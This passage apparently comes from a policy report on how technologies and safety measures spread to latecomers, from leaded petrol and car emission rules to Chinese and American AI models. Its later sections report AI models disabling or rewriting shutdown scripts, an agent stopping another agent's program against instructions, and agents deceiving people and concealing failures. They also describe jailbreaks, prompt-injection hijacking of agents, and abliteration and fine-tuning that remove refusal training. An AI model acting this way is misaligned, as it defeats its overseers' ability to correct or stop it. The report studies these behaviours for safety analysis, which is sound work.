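*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates both margins for 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. According to its summary, the average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The detailed results imply a larger fall, since the only technologies in the sample invented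 after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, which had average lags of seven and two years.

Developing economies have been catching up on this measure. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was 1.2 per cent shorter in developing economies and 0.7 per cent shorter in advanced ones. Over a century, that would cut the lag by about 70 per cent in developing economies and by half in advanced ones.

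Use has not caught up in the same way. Fink and colleagues put the intensity of use in developing economies at 53 per cent of the advanced level. That may be too high, because the average seems to include the advanced economies. A regression in the same paper that separates the two groups gives 44 per cent. The table shows the pattern for some of the technologies, averaged across all countries in the sample.

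| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135 |

The internet reached most countries in the sample within a few years, but the gap in its use is about as large as the gap for electricity, which is a century older. Mobile networks seem to break this pattern, but the data for 2G, 3G and 4G count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. Fink and colleagues regard mobile networks as strong evidence of leapfrogging. The figures show that developing countries built networks quickly, but not that people there use them more.

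The estimates also cover only 57 per cent of the combinations of country and technology, because the rest gave results that were implausible or too imprecise to use.

Safety measures can also arrive before people use them. Huawei had rules for secure programming years before British inspectors found that its programmers often ignored them. A dataset that recorded only whether a company had such rules would have counted Huawei as an adopter.

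### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to improve engine performance. The lead poisoned people who breathed the exhaust, whether or not they drove, and children were especially vulnerable. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, according to Global Issues' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’* (2021). Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, and Algeria was the last, in 2021, according to Our World in Data.

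The economist Hank Hilton compared how long different countries took to get rid of lead once they began. Those that started late generally finished faster. Much of their speed came from what Hilton called giant steps, very large reductions within two years. Hilton thought the most likely reason was that they had learned from the countries that went first.

One useful lesson may have been that older cars could run on unleaded petrol. *The Phase-Out of Leaded Gasoline in the EU* (Löfgren and Hammar, 1999) cites evidence that unleaded petrol made no significant difference to the expected maintenance costs of cars without catalytic converters. A government that knew this could ban leaded petrol without waiting for drivers to replace their cars.

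Catalytic converters could also explain why countries that started late phased out leaded petrol quickly. Lead ruins converters, so a country that imports modern cars needs unleaded petrol even if its government knows nothing about lead poisoning. The United States first required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel mainly to protect converters. Löfgren and Hammar therefore included the share of cars with converters in their analysis of European countries, along with fuel prices and income. Late starters probably had more of these cars when they began, which would have made a quick phase-out easier even if they had learned nothing from other countries.

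Comparing only completed phase-outs can also make late starters look faster than they were. If a study ends in 2000, a country that began in 1995 is counted only if it finished in five years or less. Event-history analysis can deal with this problem by keeping unfinished countries in the sample.

Even a real gain in speed may not make up for the delay. A country that removed lead from petrol between 1975 and 1990 exposed its children for ten years less than one that did so between 1995 and 2000, although the second country was faster. Many governments also acted long after the knowledge was available. Almost all low- and middle-income countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a partnership to end its use.

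### Rules for coal-fired power stations

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs and cause acid rain. The equipment that removes these gases is an add-on safety measure, and companies rarely install it unless a government makes them.

Lovely and Popp (2008), in *Trade, Technology, and the Environment*, recorded when 45 countries first regulated each of these pollutants from coal-fired power stations. Countries that did so after 1980 were generally much poorer when they acted than the pioneers had been. This supports the optimistic guess, because it suggests that latecomers can adopt some protections at an earlier stage of development than the leaders could.

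Lovely and Popp think cheaper technology is part of the reason. The first countries to regulate gave companies a reason to invent better equipment, which later ones could import. They measured the available technology by patents on pollution-control devices and estimated how it affected the chance that a country would regulate in a given year. Their results support the view that developing countries with better access to this technology through trade regulated earlier.

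Trade also had an effect in the opposite direction. Pollution controls make electricity more expensive, which raises manufacturers' costs. A factory protected by import restrictions might pass most of a $10-per-unit increase on to its customers. A small exporter that has to accept the world price bears the whole increase, so it has more reason to lobby against the controls. Lovely and Popp found that protected markets and large economies were more likely to regulate, which fits this argument. Coal quality and election years also mattered.

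After 1980, scientists learned more about the damage from air pollution, and people in poor countries could see what rich countries had done about it. These changes could also explain why countries began to regulate at lower incomes, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the stock of patents, which was growing over the same years.

The data also record when a government passed a rule, but not whether power stations obeyed it. Some evidence from China suggests that rules had an effect. When Lovely and Popp wrote, most Chinese power stations had equipment to remove dust, which the government had regulated first, but only the newest had controls for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

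### Emission standards for cars

Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied when countries first adopted comprehensive limits on car exhaust, defined as limits at least as strict as early Japanese, American or European standards that carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet. Only Japan and the United States had such limits in 1976. The number of countries rose to 46 by 2000 and to 67, including 36 developing countries, by 2009.

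Saikawa's statistical analysis covers 129 countries over about 20 years. Saikawa concludes that countries adopted the standards to stay competitive in the international car market. A country could face direct pressure when the countries it exported to adopted standards, or indirect pressure when rival exporters to those countries did. The model also allowed for pressure from international organisations, imitation of respected countries and learning from others' experience.

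Some carmakers had good reason to ask for stricter rules. A company that has already redesigned its cars for a strict export market has higher costs at home than a rival that has not, unless the government holds both to the same standard. Europe's early response to the American limits also followed commercial interests. Germany and Britain, which had large car industries and exported many cars, proposed adopting the American standards, but France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the idea.

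Saikawa also shows that Brazilian and Chinese car exports grew after the two countries adopted standards. This suggests that the rules did not ruin their industries, but not that the rules helped, since both industries might have expanded anyway.

The export explanation is hardest to apply to China. Saikawa interviewed 41 managers, researchers, officials and professors and concluded that companies with clean technology had lobbied the government to adopt European standards, while many domestic companies opposed them. But Saikawa and Urpelainen, in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, argue that exports cannot explain China's decision, because its manufacturers could not yet compete abroad. They suggest that a developing country with a lot of foreign investment can use strict standards to make foreign companies bring better technology.

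The second explanation fits Gallagher's finding that American carmakers did not bring pollution controls to China until the law required them. Both explanations can be true at once, since the companies that already had clean technology were often joint ventures with foreign carmakers. Neither explains much about why Nepal and Bangladesh adopted standards, because those countries don't export cars in significant numbers. Their governments may simply have wanted cleaner air, and importing cars that already met a foreign standard was a cheap way to get it.

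### When export markets raise standards

The political scientist David Vogel called this upward pull the California effect, because California's strict limits on car exhaust spread to other American states and then abroad. The law professor Anu Bradford later described a similar Brussels effect, in which companies follow European Union rules around the world because they need European customers and find it cheaper to make one product for everyone.

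The last condition is important. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year at home and also sells cars in a country with strict exhaust rules. If cleaner exhaust equipment costs $200 per car, fitting it to the home cars would cost $20 million a year. The company will make all its cars clean if a separate production line for the strict market costs $30 million a year, but it will sell the dirtier version at home if the line costs only $5 million. The crash tests in Latin America showed that carmakers do sell less safe versions in some countries. A software company can often switch a feature on in one country and off in another for almost nothing, so a strict market may have less influence on the software sold elsewhere.

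Export markets also have less influence over how companies make a product than over what is in it, as with the solvents used in Korean chip factories. A customs officer can check a car's exhaust but not the air in the factory that built it. Buyers can ask for a certificate about the factory, but its reliability depends on the inspection behind it. Saikawa cites research by Prakash and Potoski in which an environmental management standard, ISO 14001, spread through trade as buyers asked for it.

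### Weak enforcement

The studies by Lovely and Popp and by Saikawa both measure written rules. If late adopters pass strict laws but don't enforce them, the data will make those countries look more protective than they are.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditing can affect compliance with a legal standard. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Because the factories chose and paid the auditors, many auditors reported pollution just within the legal limit when it was actually above it. A team led by the economist Esther Duflo randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and checked their work at random. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and their factories then cut their pollution, even though the legal limit was the same for both groups.

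Weak enforcement is also a problem in rich countries and among established companies. In 2015 Volkswagen, one of the world's largest carmakers, admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Europe's rules had looked strict for years, and other countries had copied them. If a latecomer adopts a leader's test, the same ways of cheating on it can still work.

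### Moving pollution to places with weaker rules

Strict rules might also push dangerous production abroad instead of making it safer. Economists call the places that attract it pollution havens. Broner, Bustos and Carvalho (2012) found in *Sources of Comparative Advantage in Polluting Industries* that countries with laxer environmental rules specialise more in polluting industries.

The cause could also run the other way, because a country that depends on dirty industries may keep its rules weak to protect them. Broner and colleagues addressed this by using differences in regulation that come from the weather. Where the air disperses pollution quickly, people suffer less from it and governments have less reason to regulate. The weather does not depend on which industries a country has, so these differences can help to isolate the effect of the rules. That effect was comparable in size to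 the effect of having more physical capital, one of the standard explanations for what countries export.

Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, found that air pollution from American factories fell by 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008, although output rose. Most of the fall came from making the same products with less pollution, which they attribute largely to stricter regulation. If relocation had been the main cause, the United States would have shifted towards cleaner kinds of products, so rich countries did not necessarily become cleaner mainly by sending their dirty factories abroad.

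The two findings are compatible, because lax rules can attract some polluting production even if most factories in strict countries stay and clean up. The production that moves may still be a large share of a latecomer's industry.

Companies can also export the hazardous product itself. Probe International (2011), in a case study of leaded petrol, describes how American refiners built up foreign markets for it while the United States was phasing it out. The refiners did not cut their capacity to make leaded petrol by much until the late 1990s, after new American rules required them to. So for years the leader's safety rule protected Americans while the refiners kept supplying leaded petrol to countries that had not yet banned it.

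## What it costs AI latecomers to copy capability and to copy safety

The imitators Mansfield studied spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator, partly because they had to build their own factories. An AI developer needs computers instead, and can rent them. It can also download some of its rivals' models and query others over the internet, so copying capability takes months rather than years. The cost of copying safety is harder to estimate. Some protections cost almost nothing to run, while others need people or time that a latecomer may not have.

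### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one capability score and compares when different developers reached similar scores. Two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a wider range of skills.

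| Tester | Followers | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Combined score | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | Combined score | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | Several fields, including software, science and hacking | About 8 |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | Overall capability | About 6 |
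| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |

A new model rarely gets the same score as an older one, so anyone measuring its lag in months has to choose a comparison. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 lists three options: the nearest frontier model above, the nearest one below, or a smooth line through all the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, falls between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's scale. It came out eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro.

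The size of the gap also depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 per cent, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, Opus 4.8 61 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. The best models are close to the maximum on the science test, so it no longer separates them. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 per cent between American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives one of around 3 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because a few percentage points might take weeks to close on one test and many months on another.

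Developers tend to rate their models closer to the frontier than outside testers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had kept private. DeepSeek also claimed near parity for V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI's findings call for some caution because it belongs to a government competing with China, but both models also trailed in the British tests.

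The real gap can be longer than any of these figures because they compare release dates, and developers may hold finished models back. The real gap is the measured gap plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower did. If the leader waits three months before release and the follower waits one, a measured gap of four months is really six.

Restricted models have a similar effect. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In CAISI's test of writing programs that exploit flaws in a web browser, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and GLM-5.2 21 per cent. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles GLM-5.2's gap to the top score, from 20 to 36 percentage points. The gap between released models shows how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with similar hacking abilities, while the gap including unreleased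 models is more relevant to how long a leader could pause without losing its lead.

Rankings also change quickly. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one measure in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September.

### How capability spreads

A leader can help its rivals just by showing that something works. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but everyone could see that a model improved if it reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, four months later. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) calls this the most significant example of AI knowledge leaking, because competitors could put their effort into an approach they knew would succeed.

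Published research and open-weight models spread more of the detail. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly assembled teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1. Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them, as engineers did in the chip industry.

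The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen as well. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with little more than a quarter of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier, and K2.5 is far more capable. K2.5 also scored almost as well as GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computing, less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and neither figure includes failed experiments, staff or data. Still, a tenth is far below the share of the original cost that Mansfield found imitators spent on ordinary products.

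In December 2024, DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many people first got the idea that copying was cheap from this figure. DeepSeek said that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of buying chips. The estimate was fair for that final run, but a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have built V3, because it would not have known how to design the run.

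Annual spending gives a better idea of the whole cost. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and its Chinese rival MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai was only about six months behind the frontier in June 2026. Some of Anthropic's spending presumably went on serving its much larger customer base, so the difference in research costs may be smaller.

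### The dispute over distillation

The most disputed way of catching up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

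In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of breaking such rules on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. It describes shared premium subscriptions and intermediaries that disguised where requests came from. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

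Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal. Reuters also reports that one American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

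Distillation appears cheap based on the known numbers, but how much it helps is unclear. Before the agencies' advisory, Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens, the list price for Opus 4.5, the answers would have cost $800,000 in total. They would have contained 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But that percentage is a poor guide to their value, because a small amount of very good data can have a large effect, especially late in training.

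Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation. HeTheir argument is that answers from a frontier model give a follower a very good start in teaching its own model to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it further behind in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, than in the later stages that refine a model's behaviour. One would expect this pattern if distillation mattered, since it helps most in the later stages, but the judgement is one commentator's impression.

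Better evidence has come from attempts to stop distillation. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That suggests distillation was saving Z.ai useful time. But the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, the same month, so it could still make progress. Access to computing power may matter at least as much. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to data centres abroad.

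tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Gan's equation for catch-up time makes nearly the same division, and its answer depends heavily on the size of each part. To measure the contribution of distillation properly, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data.

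Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 could not fully take over the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. That same month, K3 ranked third for general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This could be because American developers block many requests for exploits, which leaves a follower with fewer good answers to copy. If so, a leader's filters slow the spread of the abilities they cover.

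### What the protections cost

A latecomer can read about most safety methods, but it may lack other things that it needs to use them.

| Measure | Is the method public? | What a latecomer may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Good examples of borderline requests |
| Input and output filters | Mostly, and some filters are free to download | Records of real attacks, and control over how people run the model |
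| Dangerous-capability tests | Many tests for hacking, fewer for biology | Experts to build tests and interpret results |
| Outside evaluation | Partly, since evaluators keep some questions private | An evaluator it trusts with an unreleased model |
| Security of model weights | General guidance is, but companies hide their own defences | Security specialists and well-protected data centres |
| Safety staff | They publish much of their research | People who have worked on frontier models |
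| Delay before release | There is no method to learn | Money and customers that can wait |

In refusal training, a developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a few hundred such examples made a model much safer. Developers rarely separate the cost of refusal training from the cost of other training, but a few hundred examples take very little computing. However, *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training reasoning models to be safer made them reason less accurately.

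Deciding what to refuse takes more skill. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to write exploits when the task had no obviously malicious purpose, even though those exploits could be just as dangerous.

Filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 per cent in its tests. They also added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. By January 2026 Anthropic had a version that added only about 1 per cent. It first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. A latecomer can copy the newer design without ever running the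 more demanding one, which is a good example of Gerschenkron's advantages of backwardness applied to safety, but it still has to train the filters for its own model. Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba have released simpler filters that anyone can download.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also cheap. AISI uses a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the ten attempts that AISI makes with each model would cost between $12 and $850. AISI also gives each model 70 shorter hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At Opus 4.5's rate per token, those tasks would cost at most about $740.

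Those prices cover only the use of the model. Specialists had to build the simulated network, and someone has to make sure that the test works. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a set of instructions from Z.ai, and it repeated some of the company's tests to check for mistakes in its own setup. A latecomer with little absorptive capacity can afford a test for dangerous abilities long before it can judge the result, so it could easily miss a similar mistake.

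Outside evaluation may cost an open-weight developer almost nothing. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission, and published its assessment about three weeks after the release. By then, however, anyone else could have downloaded the model too.

Offering a model online shortly before publishing its weights can give outsiders time to test it. Moonshot offered K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. Testing before any release requires more trust. American companies have given CAISI versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, and a Chinese company might hesitate to give a foreign government the same access.

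Strong safeguards cost more than basic ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Developers usually find such weaknesses by paying skilled people to attack their models. In one public trial in 2025, Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to people who got past its filters, on top of its own staff costs.

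Safety staff are a fixed cost, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for someone to lead its work on severe risks at $555,000 a year plus shares. Ten people at half that salary would cost about $2.8 million a year. This is 2.6 per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, but about 0.02 per cent of OpenAI's revenue of roughly $13 billion. Chinese salaries are probably lower, but the gap between the two percentages would still be large.

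The cost of securing model weights is harder to estimate because companies keep most details of their defences and spending private. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The higher levels need specialised equipment and strict limits on what a company's own researchers can do, which slows their work. A developer that publishes its weights avoids most of this cost because they no longer need protection from theft.

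Delay is probably the biggest burden of safety work for a company trying to catch up. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023, while the Financial Times reported in 2025 that some testers of newer OpenAI models had only days. If a company is four months behind, an extra month of testing increases its lag by a quarter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth place in the rankings in about two months. If Moonshot had spent that time on testing before release, K3 would have entered in ninth place and attracted much less attention.

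### Whether distillation copies safe behaviour

A follower that trains its model on a leader's answers won't necessarily copy the leader's caution. If it asks only about mathematics and programming, the answers will contain hardly any refusals. If it asks dangerous questions, the leader's model may refuse, but the follower can easily delete those refusals before training. The leader's filters don't transfer, because they are separate programs.

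Distillation can even weaken protections that a model already had. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a Llama model with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The distilled version reasoned better but was less safe. Earlier experiments found that further training on harmless material can also make a model refuse less often, so the loss of safety may come as much from the extra training itself as from anything in R1's answers.

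Some traits pass between models unnoticed. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), researchers gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. But this happened only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model, which is not usually the case when a company distils a competitor's model. A latecomer therefore cannot count on inheriting a leader's good behaviour this way, though it is also less likely to inherit hidden faults.

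Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. Nobody outside Z.ai knows which of its refusals came from the company's own safety training and which, if any, came from distillation. A company that distils has to add safe behaviour as a separate step, either by deliberately including refusals in the data it copies or by training them in afterwards.

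### Why open weights make safeguards removable

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with copies that other people download. Some hosting companies may add their own filters, but a person who wants to misuse the model can run it privately. AISI points out that this loss of control is permanent, because nobody can recall the copies.

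Refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, but users can remove it. One method, called abliteration, compares a model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it answers. The difference often lies mainly along a single direction, and blocking that direction stops most refusals while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. *Badllama 3* (2024) instead used further training to undo a large Llama model's safety training in about half an hour on a single chip. Results like CAISI's for GLM-5.2 therefore show how a model behaves before anyone tampers with it.

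A developer can make tampering less useful by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out texts on hazardous biology, which added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive attempts to retrain them, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. Filtering is much closer to a built-in safety measure, because everyone who downloads the model gets it and cannot easily undo it. However, the experiments used fairly small models, which could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. The method would also be harder to apply to hacking, where the dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary programming.

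### Which protections are cheap to copy

Basic refusal training, modern filters and existing hacking tests are cheap for a latecomer that keeps its weights private. They cost little to run compared with training a competitive model, and leaders have already paid for much of the research. Experienced staff, tests for new dangers and strong security are not cheap, because each company has to pay for its own. Each company also has to set aside its own time for safety work before release. Published figures are scarcest for these four items. Salaries and release dates give some indication, but companies seldom say what they spend on safety staff or security.

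An open-weight latecomer saves money on security and gets some outside testing for free, but it cannot rely on filters, and others can remove its refusal training. Removing dangerous material from the training data is the main cheap protection it has left. Otherwise, it has to test the model carefully before publishing the weights and be willing to keep them private if the results are bad, which could mean giving up the release that was meant to win customers.

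## How AI latecomers have behaved so far

Basic refusal training and existing tests cost little, so few latecomers can blame a lack of money for omitting them. Outsiders can partly check whether latecomers use them by reading the test results and rules that companies publish and by running their own tests on the models. Each kind of evidence has gaps, and most of it concerns Chinese companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of being late from the effect of being Chinese.

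### What developers publish

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the count. The second and third rows of the table were calculated from it by subtraction.

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
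|---|---|---|
| Result for that model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result for that model, available only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, apparently, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

AI models may have been tested for safety even if no results were published. CAICT, a Chinese government institute, evaluated 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute's tests have identified high risks, but it has kept most of the results anonymous. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, but accepted that the company might have run some privately. Private tests are still less useful than published ones, because outsiders cannot check them and other developers cannot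 learn from them.

The count also treats every release alike. The nine companies each released about 17 models per year, and many were probably small or specialised versions of a main model. If one release in ten was a flagship, and all 31 results were for flagships, then 36 per cent of flagships had a published result, which would still be low but ten times the headline figure.

SemiAnalysis's figures do not cover American companies, so they cannot show how far behind the Chinese companies are. American leaders normally publish a long safety report, often called a system card, with each flagship model, but they have sometimes skipped or delayed it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could use the model. The difference between the leaders and the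 Chinese latecomers is probably real, but measuring it would require applying the same rules to both.

### How latecomers' models behave in tests

The American testing centre CAISI reported some of the worst results for a latecomer in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, and in a simulated office they sent phishing emails and stole passwords. CAISI's parent, the American commerce department, was not neutral, since its secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. But the differences were very large, and Chinese testers have since found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models too.

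Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. None of the publicly known attacks hijacked an agent built on it, and it withstood more automated attacks than other Chinese open-weight models, but fewer than the American models. CAISI notes that Z.ai itself had published no results on safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, K3 carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

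A fairer comparison is between how latecomers and leaders handled models of similar capability. In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and added filters and monitoring before releasing it. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and rated GLM-5.2 level with the later GPT-5.2. Yet GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, and anyone could download it. Overall capability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. Even so, this is the best evidence for the pessimistic guess, because it suggests that a latecomer had weaker protections against shared harm than a leader with a similar model.

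DeepSeek has improved since 2025. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026, without funding or special access from the company. The group found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios where it could commit blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced that to 2 per cent. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

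DeepSeek paid for a separate evaluation of the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek had no control over the findings and agreed the fee in advance. The model was substantially safer than the April version, but it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

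A model from a leading developer has behaved similarly. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested OpenAI's o3, then one of the most capable models available.

| Model | Condition | Interfered with shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Warned of shutdown | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Told to allow shutdown | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No external guardrails | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | With guardrails | 12% |
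| OpenAI o3 | Not told to allow shutdown | 79% |
| OpenAI o3 | Told to allow shutdown | 7% |

The three groups used different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the models. It does show that resisting shutdown is not limited to latecomers' models. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on Chinese models, like those running on American ones, have deceived people and concealed failures.

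Concordia AI also attacked V4 Pro with jailbreaks adapted to it, which lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but people who download the model can leave them out. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. Its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and proprietary models, although it exceeded human baselines on some biology tests.

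### Models that recognise a test

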